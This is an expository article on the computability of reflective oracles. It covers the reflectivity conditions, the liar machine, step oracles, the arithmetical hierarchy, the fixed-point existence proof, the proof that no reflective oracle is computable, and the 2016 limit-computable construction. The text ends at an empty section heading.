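# Computability of Reflective Oracles and Their Approximations

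## Reflective oracles and the levels of computability

In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a program's questions in a single step, however hard they are. Logicians use oracles to compare the difficulty of problems that no algorithm can solve. A reflective oracle answers questions about what randomized programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle.

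Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, motivate the device with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads, the second can work that out and play tails, but then the first can work that out too and should have played tails. Simulating each other does not help, because neither program would ever finish. A halting oracle, which reports whether a program ever stops, does not help either, because it covers only ordinary programs and the players are now programs with a halting oracle.

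The same obstacle blocks a predictor that is part of the world it predicts. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, gives this as the original reason for the work. Reflective oracles avoid this obstacle by answering some questions at random, but no algorithm computes one. Describing how uncomputable they are requires two sets of terms, one for randomized programs and one for degrees of uncomputability.

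### Programs that flip coins

A probabilistic Turing machine is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) that can also read random bits. Here it can query an oracle as well. Given a finite string of bits x, a machine T outputs 1, outputs 0, or never answers. λ(1|x) is the probability that it outputs 1, and λ(0|x) is the probability that it outputs 0. These probabilities are taken over both T's random bits and any randomness in the oracle's answers.

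The probabilities λ(1|x) and λ(0|x) need not add up to 1. For example, suppose a machine M ignores its input and flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs 1. On tails, it flips again, outputting 0 on heads and looping forever on tails. Then λ(1|x) = 1/2 and λ(0|x) = 1/4, and M outputs nothing with the remaining probability 1/4.

Machines of this kind can describe long sequences even though each run produces one bit. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains how to do this by treating the input as the bits so far and the output as the next bit. The probability of a string is then the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. For example, the probability of 101 is λ(1|ε) · λ(0|1) · λ(1|10), where ε is the empty string. Because a machine may loop forever, the probabilities of x0 and x1 may sum to less than the probability of x. A function ν with ν(x) ≥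 ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every x is a semimeasure. If equality always holds and the empty string has probability 1, it is a probability measure.

No algorithm can list exactly the programs that always halt, which rules out the tidier approach of banning machines that loop. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces this to a diagonal argument. Given a computable list f₁, f₂, … of all functions that programs compute without ever looping, the function whose value at n is fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and would differ from every function on the list. An algorithm can easily list all programs, including those that loop, so a theory that covers every computable hypothesis has to allow semimeasures. Solomonoff induction, the best-known such theory, predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that might be generating it, giving more weight to shorter ones.

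A query is a triple (T, x, p), where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. It represents the question of whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. An oracle O assigns each query a number in [0, 1], the probability that O answers 1 rather than 0. Calls are independent, even on the same query, so these probabilities describe the oracle completely.

### The two conditions, and the liar

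Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions on every query (T, x, p):

- if λ(1|x) > p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty;
- if λ(0|x) > 1 − p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

In every other case, any answer is acceptable, including a random one. The probabilities on the left are those of T running with the oracle being tested. This circularity is the whole difficulty, because changing one entry in the table can change how other machines behave, and therefore which answers the conditions require elsewhere.

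For a machine that halts with probability 1, λ(0|x) = 1 − λ(1|x), so the second condition applies exactly when λ(1|x) is below p. The oracle must therefore answer correctly unless λ(1|x) = p. It has more freedom when a machine may loop forever. For M, the conditions force the answer 1 when p is below 1/2 and the answer 0 when p is above 3/4. Between 1/2 and 3/4, inclusive, they don't force an answer, and the width of this interval is the probability that M never halts.

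An early version of the definition gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability 1 whatever the oracle does. Fallenstein (2015) removed this restriction in *Multibit reflective oracles*. The game theory paper by Fallenstein and colleagues first states the conditions for machines that halt with probability 1, then extends them to other machines in its closing pages.

The standard test case is a machine T that queries the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer, which is 0 or 1. T can refer to its own source code by Kleene's recursion theorem. It submits the query (T, ε, 1/2) to find out whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a and 0 with probability a.

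If a is less than 1/2, then T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the first condition forces the answer 1. This makes a equal to 1, which is a contradiction. If a is greater than 1/2, then T outputs 0 with probability above 1/2, so the second condition forces the answer 0. This makes a equal to 0, which is also a contradiction. If a = 1/2, then T outputs each bit with probability 1/2, so neither condition applies and the oracle's answer may be random. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with 1 with probability 1/2.

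Randomness is necessary here. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, consider a more obvious repair, an oracle that returns whatever bit the program outputs, or an arbitrary bit if the program loops. No such oracle can exist, because the liar always halts and outputs the opposite of what the oracle returned.

The argument also works for thresholds other than one half. Suppose the liar queries itself at a rational threshold p between 0 and 1 and again does the opposite of the answer. The same case analysis (a derivation made in the text) rules out both 1 − a > p and 1 − a < p, so the oracle has to answer 1 with probability exactly 1 − p. Therefore, for every rational number between 0 and 1, there is some query that a reflective oracle must answer with 1 with exactly that probability.

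### A free zone or a single threshold

The general definition does not require an oracle's answers inside the free zone to be consistent with each other. For M, the machine that loops a quarter of the time, an oracle could answer 0 at p = 0.55 and 1 at p = 0.7. The two conditions permit this, even though the first answer implies a probability of at most 0.55 and the second implies a probability of at least 0.7.

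A stricter definition rules this out. For each machine T and input x, there must be a single number q in the interval [λ(1|x), 1 − λ(0|x)] such that the oracle answers 1 whenever p < q and 0 whenever p > q. It may randomize only at p = q. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) calls such an oracle a step reflective oracle, because its answers drop from 1 to 0 in a single step as p increases.

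They credit the definition to the 2015 game theory paper, which is right in substance but slightly generous as a matter of wording. That paper's stated conditions are the two general ones, and the threshold q turns up only inside its existence proof, as an auxiliary function called "eval". Fallenstein had already built the idea into the definition itself in January 2015. There an oracle is a pair of functions, one giving the answers and the other giving the full probability distribution that the answers must match, with invented probabilities filling in wherever a machine stops producing output. (That post uses 1 and 0 the other way round from the later papers.)

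Every step reflective oracle meets the two general conditions, because p lies below q if λ(1|x) > p and above q if λ(0|x) > 1 − p. The converse fails, as the odd answers about M show. For machines that halt with probability 1, the two definitions coincide because q has only one possible value.

Both definitions are useful. The general one makes one important proof a little simpler, according to Wyeth and colleagues, but it covers only machines whose output is 0 or 1. With a larger alphabet, each symbol has its own threshold, and the thresholds must sum to 1 to serve as probabilities. An oracle that answers haphazardly across a free zone has no such thresholds.

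### Filling in the lost probability

A step reflective oracle contains a full probability for every machine, which a binary search can extract. Suppose the oracle's threshold for M is q = 0.6. The search first queries p = 1/2 and gets 1, so q lies in the upper half. It then gets 0 at 3/4, 0 at 5/8 and 1 at 9/16, which places q between 0.5625 and 0.625. Each further query halves the interval. If the search queries q exactly, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to q because q is an endpoint of both halves and every later answer selects the half that contains it.

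The search finds the completion, which gives output 1 a probability of 0.6 and therefore output 0 a probability of 0.4. M itself outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.25. The oracle splits the remaining 0.25, adding 0.1 to the probability of 1 and 0.15 to the probability of 0. In general, the completion never lowers the probability of an output, and it leaves a machine that always halts unchanged. The search uses only M's description, which it puts into the queries, and never runs M.

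The split of the missing quarter was arbitrary, and another reflective oracle may divide it differently. A single oracle may also treat two machines differently even if their output probabilities are identical. There are many reflective oracles, and results about them often depend on the choice of oracle.

Under the general definition the search still converges, but it may converge to different values on different runs. One example, derived in this text, is a machine that never halts on any input. Neither condition constrains the oracle's answers about this machine, so there is a reflective oracle that flips a fair coin when the threshold is exactly 1/2, answers 1 at every higher threshold, and answers 0 at every lower one. If the coin gives 1, the search moves up, receives only 1s, and converges to 1. If it gives 0, the search converges to 0. The limit, which Leike and colleagues write as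 p*, is therefore a random variable, and no single run can serve as the machine's completed probability. They use the expected value E[p*] instead, which is 1/2 in this example.

An expectation is harder to obtain than a limit, but a construction from the July 2015 talk on *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* makes it possible. The construction uses a new machine N that runs the search for M. At every stage, N queries the oracle at the current threshold and flips a fair coin. On heads, N outputs the answer. On tails, it uses the answer to halve the interval and continues.

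N stops at stage i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so it stops with probability 1. The answer at stage i is the i-th binary digit of p*, so N outputs 1 with probability E[p*]. Because N almost surely stops, the oracle's answers about N switch at exactly one point even under the general definition. A second binary search, with N in the queries, therefore always converges to E[p*]. Wyeth and colleagues reach the same result with a slightly different sampling machine. Under the step definition, this construction is unnecessary because the first search's limit is not random.

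Leike and colleagues call a semimeasure reflective-oracle-computable if a probabilistic Turing machine with access to a reflective oracle can compute it. Every completion belongs to this class, by the argument just given.

### Three kinds of approximation

Everything so far assumes an oracle. The second set of terms describes what an ordinary program can do without one. No program can print the whole answer for a function with real values, so these terms distinguish the kinds of approximation a program can compute.

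The best sort of approximation comes with an error bound. A function f is computable if some program, given x and any desired precision, returns a number within that precision of f(x). Wyeth and colleagues prefer the word "estimable", because "computable" might also mean that the program returns the exact value. For example, suppose a machine flips a fair coin until the first heads, then outputs 1 if the number of flips was odd and 0 if it was even. The probability of a 1 is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or 2/3. A program can estimate this without the formula by following every sequence of up to k flips and adding up the probabilities of those that lead to a 1. Only the sequence of k tails has not yet led to an output, and its probability is 2⁻ᵏ, so the total is off by at most 2⁻ᵏ.

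A function f is lower semicomputable if a program can produce approximations to f(x) that never decrease and that converge to it, with no bound on the error required. Upper semicomputable functions are approximated from above in the same way. The natural example of a lower semicomputable function is the output probability of an arbitrary machine without an oracle. A program explores the tree of possible coin flips, and whenever it finds a branch of length l on which the machine halts with output 1, it adds 2⁻ˡ to a running total. The total converges to λ(1|x), but at any moment some branches may still be running, and the program cannot determine which of them will eventually halt. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the semimeasures generated by machines without an oracle are exactly those whose next-bit probabilities are lower semicomputable.

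If a machine halts with probability 1, the rising total for output 1 gives a lower bound on λ(1|x), and 1 minus the total for output 0 gives an upper bound. The bounds converge, so λ(1|x) is computable. If the machine sometimes loops, a gap remains between the bounds, equal to the probability that it loops. The reflectivity conditions don't constrain the oracle's answers in this gap, and the oracle assigns the missing probability to the outputs when it completes a semimeasure.

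The tree search does not work for machines with an oracle, because the weight of a branch depends on how likely the oracle was to give each answer along it, and the program adding up the weights has no way to look up those probabilities.

Limit computability is the weakest kind of approximation. A function f is limit computable if some computable function φ(x, k) converges to f(x) as k grows. The guesses φ(x, k) can move up and down, and the rate of convergence need not be known. For example, let f(A, B) be 1 if program A halts and program B does not, and 0 otherwise. We start with the guess 0 and run both programs. We change the guess to 1 if A halts while B is still running, and back to 0 if B halts later. The guess changes at most twice and settles on the right value, but we can't generally tell whether a guess of 1 is final, because B might still halt.

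Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare φ to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment for a provisional answer. The comparison is fair, with the caveat that although the answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, nothing indicates when that is.

### The halting problem and the limit lemma

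The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. No algorithm solves it. If one did, a program could run that algorithm on its own code, then loop forever if the answer was "halts" and halt if the answer was "loops", so the answer would be wrong either way. This is the same kind of contradiction as the liar paradox, but randomizing the answer can't avoid it here because the halting problem requires a definite yes or no.

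We can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. Sets whose members can be confirmed by a computation like this form the class Σ1. For each such set, there is a relation R that a program can check, and n is in the set exactly when there is a number m such that R(n, m). For the halting problem, m is the number of steps after which the program stops. The class Π1 has "for all m" in place of "there is a number m", and the set of programs that never halt is an example. Δ1 contains the sets that belong to both classes. These are exactly the decidable sets, because a program can search for a witness to membership and a witness to non-membership in parallel, and one of the searches must succeed.

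The next level up adds a second quantifier. Σ2 consists of the sets whose definition has the form "there is an m such that for all k, R(n, m, k)", Π2 reverses the two quantifiers, and Δ2 again consists of the sets in both classes. For example, the set of pairs of programs in which the first halts and the second doesn't is in Δ2. nLab's *arithmetical hierarchy* describes these levels as a classification of sets of natural numbers by the complexity of the formulas that define them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives an equivalent description in terms of machines, in which each level is what a Turing machine can compute with a halting oracle for the level below.

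Leike and Hutter use the same labels for real-valued functions: Δ1 for computable, Σ1 for lower semicomputable, Π1 for upper semicomputable, and Δ2 for limit computable.

Unlike sets, real values raise the problem of ties. Suppose a program can compute a probability λ to any precision and must decide whether λ > p. If λ differs from p, a precise enough estimate settles the question. If they are equal, the program keeps refining its estimate forever. A reflective oracle must answer even when λ = p, but its definition allows any answer in that case.

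Shoenfield's limit lemma, a 1959 theorem by the logician Joseph Shoenfield, states that the following are equivalent for any set: it is limit computable, it belongs to Δ2, and a machine with a halting oracle can compute it.

If a computable sequence of guesses settles on the right answer, a machine with a halting oracle can find that answer. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the machine takes a program that searches for a change of guess after stage k and stops if it finds one, and queries the oracle about whether that program halts. When the oracle first answers no, the guess at that stage is final. Conversely, if a machine computes a set with a halting oracle, a simulation without the oracle can produce guesses that settle on the right answer. At stage k, the simulation runs the machine for k steps. Whenever the machine queries the oracle about a program, the simulation runs that program for k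 steps and answers "never halts" if it has not stopped by then. Some of these answers may be wrong at first, but a computation that finishes makes only finitely many queries, so from some stage on every answer is correct and the simulation gives the true result.

The first half of the argument also works for real values if one asks whether the guesses will ever again move by more than a chosen amount. A halting oracle therefore makes it possible to know when to stop, which a limit computation alone does not. Leike and Hutter point out that Δ2 is also the highest level an ordinary program can reach, even by successive approximation. Anything above it needs a halting oracle just to produce the guesses.

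A reflective oracle is a function from queries to numbers in [0, 1], so we can ask which of these levels contain one. The first existence proofs left this question open because they rest on a fixed-point theorem and supply no algorithm. Wyeth and colleagues recall that completed probabilities seemed like they might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. In 2016 Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which puts it in Δ2.

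## Existence proved without an algorithm, 2014–2015

Reflective oracles began in mathematical logic, in a form much harder to compute than the current one. In *Topological truth predicates*, Fallenstein (2014) was looking for a model of agents that can reason perfectly about a world containing other such agents.

That forum post uses a function θ in place of an oracle. θ takes two sentences of set theory that cannot both be true. It returns 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and any number from 0 to 1 if neither is. The sentences may mention θ itself, provided that a small enough change in θ never makes a true one false. An agent choosing between actions a and b can apply θ to the sentences "a has the higher expected utility" and "b has the higher expected utility", and take b with the probability θ returns. If the actions have equal expected utility, neither sentence is true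 and the agent may randomize, as players do in Matching Pennies.

This θ is far from computable. Sentences that don't mention θ, including every statement of arithmetic, automatically meet the proviso, and Fallenstein notes that θ gives the correct truth value for all of them. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so θ lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy (this last step is derived here).

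### From sentences to programs

In a comment under Fallenstein's post, Paul Christiano suggested replacing the sentences with randomized programs, which computer scientists would find easier to follow. He had discussed the idea with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Taylor that April, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Christiano's oracle takes a machine M and a number n. It returns a rational number, which may be random, within 1/n of the interval from the probability that M outputs 1 to one minus the probability that M outputs 0.

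Fallenstein took up the suggestion with an oracle that gives yes-or-no answers. According to jessicata's digest, this version had to answer 0 about any program that does not halt under every possible oracle. This rule lets the oracle decide whether a randomized program without oracle calls halts with probability 1. Let T be such a program, and let T′ run T and output 1 if T halts. Ask the oracle whether T′ outputs 1 with probability above 0. If T halts with probability 1, then T′ outputs 1 with probability 1, so the oracle must answer 1. Otherwise, the rule forces the answer 0.

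Deciding whether a probabilistic machine halts with probability 1 is harder than the halting problem. A Π2 property has the form "for all n there is an m such that R(n, m)". For any such property, a machine T can choose n at random, with a positive probability for every number, and then search for a suitable m. T halts with probability 1 exactly when the property holds, so the oracle decides every Π2 set. If the oracle were limit computable, every Π2 set would be in Δ2. Some Π2 sets are not in Δ2, so no oracle of this version is limit computable (a derivation made in the text).

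The January 2015 version removed the rule and left the oracle free to assign the probability lost to non-halting. Fallenstein presents the change as a simplification, but it also allowed oracles low in the hierarchy.

The same post introduced multibit oracles, which answer whether a machine's output starts with a given string. These are no more powerful than single-bit oracles, because a construction that Fallenstein credits to Marcello, a colleague, turns a single-bit oracle into a multibit one. Questions about the first bit are a special case of questions about strings, so a proof that no algorithm computes a single-bit oracle also covers multibit oracles.

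Two papers followed in 2015, and MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* presents them together. One defines agents that play a Nash equilibrium when they interact, so no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. The other adapts Solomonoff induction and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, to environments that contain equally powerful reasoners. In their talk on the second paper, Fallenstein and colleagues explained that the ordinary versions need more computing power than the environment they predict. They ended with the caveat that the real world contains no reflective oracles.

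### The fixed-point argument

The existence proof is in an appendix to the game theory paper. Fallenstein and colleagues describe an oracle with two tables. The "query" table lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The "eval" table lists, for each machine M, a probability that M outputs 1, where M includes the input and the current state of the computation.

Given any pair of tables, the proof forms a new pair that is correct about the old one. The new eval entry for M depends on M's next step:

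- If M halts, the entry is 1 for output 1 and 0 for output 0.
- If M takes an ordinary step, the entry is the old entry for the state that M moves to.
- If M flips a coin, the entry is the average of the old entries for the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If M calls the oracle, the entry is again a weighted average, with the weights taken from the old query table.

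The new query entry for M and a threshold p is 1 if the old eval entry is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the old eval entry equals p, the new query entry can be any number from 0 to 1. A pair of tables can therefore have many corrections, so the map from pairs to corrections is set-valued.

A pair that is one of its own corrections gives a reflective oracle. The paper proves by induction on t that the pair's eval entry for M is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most the probability that M does not output 0 within t steps. As t grows, these bounds converge to λ(1|x) and 1 − λ(0|x), so the entry lies between them, as the step definition requires. The query table has its threshold at the entry's value.

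The proof that such a pair exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem requires the space of tables to be convex and compact, which it is because every entry lies between 0 and 1. Each table's set of corrections must also be non-empty, convex and closed, which is why the oracle needs a whole interval of permitted answers at a tie. Finally, if a sequence of tables and a sequence of their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections must be a correction of the limiting table. This holds because if the limiting eval entry is above p, the entries in the sequence are eventually above p, and from then on every correction has a 1 in the corresponding place.

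The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way to find one. Repeated correction doesn't work, because on the liar machine's query the tables alternate forever between 0 and 1, while the right answer is 1/2. The theorem also doesn't select a particular oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

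Leike and colleagues describe the proof as non-constructive and say that it uses the axiom of choice. The proof probably doesn't need that axiom. Fallenstein's January version derives compactness from Tychonoff's theorem, which in full generality is equivalent to the axiom of choice. But there are only countably many machines and queries, and a countable product of closed intervals is compact without the axiom.

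The proof also gave no upper bound on how uncomputable the fixed point might be. The usual way to answer questions about machines with an oracle A is to use a stronger oracle that solves the halting problem for those machines. Questions about machines with the stronger oracle then require a third oracle, and so on. As Kusum (2026) describes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the best predictor for hypotheses that use A has probabilities that A cannot compute. The stronger oracle can compute them, but the same problem returns once hypotheses may use that oracle too.

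Wyeth and colleagues recall that an oracle that answers questions about the machines that use it might seem to lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. They add that the 2015 construction implicitly involved a continuous "hierarchy" of oracles. For the θ of November 2014, the impression would have been correct.

### Finite cases that an algorithm can solve

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary existence proof for a special case, and this proof does supply an algorithm. The special case is a list of n queries about machines that always halt, where each machine makes at most B oracle calls, all to queries on the list. They convert the list into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two strategies. Any Nash equilibrium of the game gives reflective answers to all n queries, so any algorithm for finding equilibria will find such answers.

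For the liar, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The main player chooses the oracle's answer. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of 1/2, the threshold in the query, and choosing 1 gives a payoff equal to the probability that the liar outputs 1. A copy player supplies the answer the liar receives. An auxiliary player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copy player, with payoffs that force the copy player to randomize exactly as the main player does. If the main player chooses 1 with probability a, the liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The main player then prefers 1 when a is below 1/2 and 0 when a is above 1/2, so the only equilibrium is a = 1/2.

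One might hope to compute a whole oracle by solving longer and longer lists of queries, since earlier answers would never need revision. By the general existence theorem, we can fix the oracle's answers to some queries and still make it reflective on all the others. If the machines on a list make only queries on that list, the oracle's other answers don't affect their behavior, so the fixed answers remain correct (a derivation made in the text).

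No program can decide which lists qualify, because it would have to determine whether every machine on a list halts and which queries each machine might make. Some machines, such as one that picks a query at random from all possible queries, don't belong on any finite list.

### No reflective oracle is computable

Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles. They remark that a similar argument shows reflective oracles are not computable, but they don't write out this argument, which is short.

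Suppose that O is a reflective oracle and that a program A computes it. Given any query and any precision, A stops and returns a number within that precision of the probability that O answers 1. Let T be a machine that has access to its own source code, ignores its input, and does the following:

1. Run A on the query (T, ε, 1/2) with precision 1/3, and call the result r.
2. If r is greater than 1/2, output 0. Otherwise, output 1.

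T always stops because A does. T uses no random bits and makes no oracle calls, so it outputs the same bit on every run.

If that bit is 1, then λ(1|ε) = 1 > 1/2, so O answers 1 with certainty. This makes r at least 2/3, so T outputs 0, a contradiction. If the bit is 0, then λ(0|ε) = 1 > 1/2, so O answers 0 with certainty. This makes r at most 1/3, so T outputs 1, again a contradiction. Therefore A does not exist.

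A randomized oracle can answer consistently about the liar because the liar receives only a random bit. T instead computes the probability that this bit is 1, which is a fixed number, and then acts to contradict it.

The argument also rules out a program that imitates the oracle by flipping coins and halts with probability 1 on every query. A second program could trace the possible coin flips and compute, to any precision, the probability that the first answers 1. The second program would then be an A, which cannot exist (a derivation made in the text).

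T always halts and never uses the oracle, so the proof still works if the reflectivity conditions apply only to ordinary programs that always halt. The right answer for any single program of this kind is easy to find by running it and looking at its output. But A must return a number for every program, including those that never halt. If A works by running the program in the query, then on the query about T, A runs T, which runs A on the same query, and neither ever finishes. Any answer about a program that never halts would be acceptable, but there is no general way for A to detect such programs. Logicians call a level of computing power that suffices to return an acceptable number for every program a PA degree.

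### Why tolerating errors does not help

Perhaps an algorithm could compute a less accurate oracle. Suppose that the oracle may miss thresholds by a margin δ and may give the wrong answer with probability η. The two conditions then become:

- if λ(1|x) > p + δ, the oracle answers 1 with probability at least 1 − η;
- if λ(0|x) > 1 − p + δ, the oracle answers 0 with probability at least 1 − η.

No algorithm computes such an oracle if δ and η are both less than 1/2. This proof and the other arguments about error tolerance below are derived in the text. The proof uses the same machine T, except that T now runs A with precision e = (1/2 − η)/2. If T outputs 1, then λ(1|ε) = 1, which is greater than 1/2 + δ. The oracle therefore answers 1 with probability at least 1 − η, so r is at least 1 − η − e, which is greater than 1/2. T then outputs 0, a contradiction. If T outputs 0, the oracle answers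 1 with probability at most η, so r is at most η + e, which is less than 1/2. T then outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.

For example, let δ and η both be 0.49. The oracle then has to be right only when the evidence is overwhelming, and even then only 51% of the time. T runs A with precision 0.005. If T outputs 1, then r is at least 0.505, and T outputs 0.

These limits on δ and η are exact. With η = 1/2, an oracle can meet the conditions by flipping a fair coin for every query. With δ = 1/2, it can answer 1 whenever p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Both oracles are computable, but their answers don't depend on the machine in the query.

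Christiano's numerical oracle fails in the same way for every n ≥ 3. Suppose a randomized program produced its answers. A machine could search through the program's coin flips until it found a sequence that leads to an answer about the machine itself, then output 0 if that answer was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The answer would then be off by at least 1/2, but the oracle's answers must be within 1/3 of the truth.

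Tolerance removes one difficulty from the fixed-point proof. The query entry can rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the eval entry goes from p − δ to p + δ, instead of jumping when the eval entry passes p. Each pair of tables then has a single correction, and a program can compute any entry of it from a few entries of the old pair. A fixed point still exists and meets the relaxed conditions with η = 0. By the argument above, however, no program computes that fixed point.

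An algorithm can produce a table that is almost consistent from each step of a computation to the next. In one such table, for deterministic programs without an oracle, a program's entry is 1/2 + 0.999ᵗ/2 if it will output 1 after t more steps, 1/2 − 0.999ᵗ/2 if it will output 0 after t more steps, and 1/2 if it will never halt.

In an exact table, a program's entry would not change as it ran, but here it changes by at most 0.0005 per step. The table is computable because a program that is still running after many steps must have an entry very close to 1/2. But the small errors add up, so a program that outputs 1 after 1,000 steps has an entry of about 0.68, and one that does so after 10,000 steps has an entry of about 0.50002. For long computations, the entry is almost the same whatever the output will be.

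Reducing the error per step doesn't solve the problem, because running times have no upper limit and the problem still occurs in longer computations. The contradiction also depends on the lack of a limit. T runs A and then acts on the result, so it takes longer than A. If an oracle only has to be correct about machines that stop within a fixed time, A can take longer than that, and the oracle then doesn't have to be correct about T. Time-bounded reflective oracles avoid the contradiction this way.

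## A reflective oracle computed in the limit, 2016

No algorithm computes a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that at least one is limit computable. According to a footnote in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Fallenstein sketched the proof and Leike developed it.

The proof works because a finite computation can refute, but never confirm, a list of proposed answers. If a list implies that a machine rarely outputs 1, but the machine has output 1 for most sequences of coin flips, then the list is wrong. The algorithm therefore goes through finite lists, discards the ones it can refute, and makes the others longer and more precise.

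### Finite tables of answers

A program can list all queries in a fixed order q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. A k-partial oracle is a table that assigns each of the first k queries a proposed probability that the oracle answers 1, chosen from the multiples of 2⁻ᵏ between 0 and 1. At level 1 the table has one entry, which can be 0, 1/2 or 1. At level 2 it has two entries with five possible values each, giving 25 tables. At level k there are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ tables, which is 729 at level 3 and 83,521 at level 4.

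To test a table, the algorithm has to run machines with it in place of an oracle. The table covers only k queries and its entries are rounded, so the algorithm runs each machine T cautiously. It allows T at most k steps. If T makes a query that is not among the first k, the run stops without an output. If T makes a query whose entry is v, there are three possibilities:

- T receives the answer 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ;
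- T receives the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ;
- otherwise, the run stops without an output.

A negative number here counts as 0. For example, if the entry at level 3 is 5/8, T receives 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4, and the run stops with the remaining probability 1/4.

This version of the rule comes from Wyeth and colleagues. The rule in the 2016 paper withholds half as much from each answer, 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, and one of the paper's lemmas fails as a result.

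Let λₖ(1|x) and λₖ(0|x) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 when it runs in this way. They are designed to be underestimates. Suppose a reflective oracle O answers every listed query with a probability within 2⁻ᵏ of the table's entry. Then T receives each answer from the table with at most the probability that it would receive that answer from O. The limits on steps and queries can only lower the probability of each output. So λₖ(1|x) is at most λ(1|x), the probability that T outputs 1 when it runs with O, and the same holds for the output 0.

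### A test that takes finite time

A k-partial oracle is k-partially reflective if it meets the two reflectivity conditions with these underestimates. For each of the first k queries (T, x, p):

- if λₖ(1|x) > p, the table's entry must be 1;
- if λₖ(0|x) > 1 − p, the table's entry must be 0.

An algorithm can check this exactly. In k steps, a machine can flip a coin or call the oracle at most k times, and each flip or call has at most three outcomes, so there are at most 3ᵏ possible runs, each with a rational probability. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of the runs that output 1 and of those that output 0, then compares the totals with p and 1 − p.

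A bad table may pass because the machines that would refute it need more than k steps, but the test never rejects a correctly rounded reflective oracle. Suppose we round the first k answers of a reflective oracle O to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, which changes each answer by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If λₖ(1|x) > p for some query, then λ(1|x) > p as well, because λₖ is an underestimate. Since O is reflective, it returns 1 with certainty on this query. Rounding leaves 1 unchanged, so the entry is 1, as the test requires. The argument for 0 is the same.

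Leike and colleagues point out that this step depends on being able to approximate output probabilities from below. If further computation could lower the probability found so far, a table might fail because of misleading early evidence. Here, every output found in the first k steps still counts at later levels.

### The test applied to the liar

The correct entry for the liar's query about itself at threshold 1/2 is 1/2. The finite test gradually narrows the entry to that value.

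Suppose k is large enough that the liar finishes and its query is on the list, and let v be the entry for that query. The liar outputs 1 when it receives 0, so λₖ(1|ε) = 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ. This is greater than 1/2 when v is less than 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ. The test then requires v to be 1, which it isn't, so the table fails. Similarly, λₖ(0|ε) = v − 2⁻ᵏ, which is greater than 1/2 when v is greater than 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. The test then requires v to be 0, so the table fails again.

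The surviving values at level k are 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ, 1/2 and 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. At level 3 these are 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8, and at level 10 they are 1/2 and 1/2 ± 1/1024. Three values remain at every finite level, but the permitted range shrinks to the single point 1/2 as k increases.

### Searching for a line of tables

The algorithm has to connect tables at different levels so that their entries converge. A table at level k + 1 extends a table at level k if no entry for the first k queries changes by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Entries at level k + 1 are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, so each old entry can stay the same or move by one step on the finer grid. The entry for the new query, qₖ₊₁, can be any value on that grid.

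For the liar, the entry 3/8 at level 3 can become 5/16, 3/8 or 7/16 at level 4. Of these, only 7/16 passes the test. At level 5, only 15/32 passes, and so on. The entries along this line are always slightly below 1/2, but they converge to it.

The search starts with a table at level 1 that passes the test. It then looks for an extension at level 2 that passes, an extension of that one at level 3, and so on. If a table has no passing extension left to try, the search backtracks to the previous level and tries the next candidate there. The search never stops, and at any moment its current table gives provisional answers to the queries listed so far.

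Both papers state that there are exactly two tables at level 1. There are three by their definition, because 0, 1/2 and 1 are all multiples of 1/2. The miscount doesn't affect the proof, which only requires the number of starting points to be finite.

The 2016 paper calls the search structure a tree, but a table can extend more than one table at the previous level. For example, an entry of 1/4 at level 2 can come from either 0 or 1/2 at level 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore describe the structure as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. They add that the search need not return to a table after exploring everything that extends that table. Whether a table can be continued forever doesn't depend on how the search reached it.

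### A wrong answer that survives for a long time

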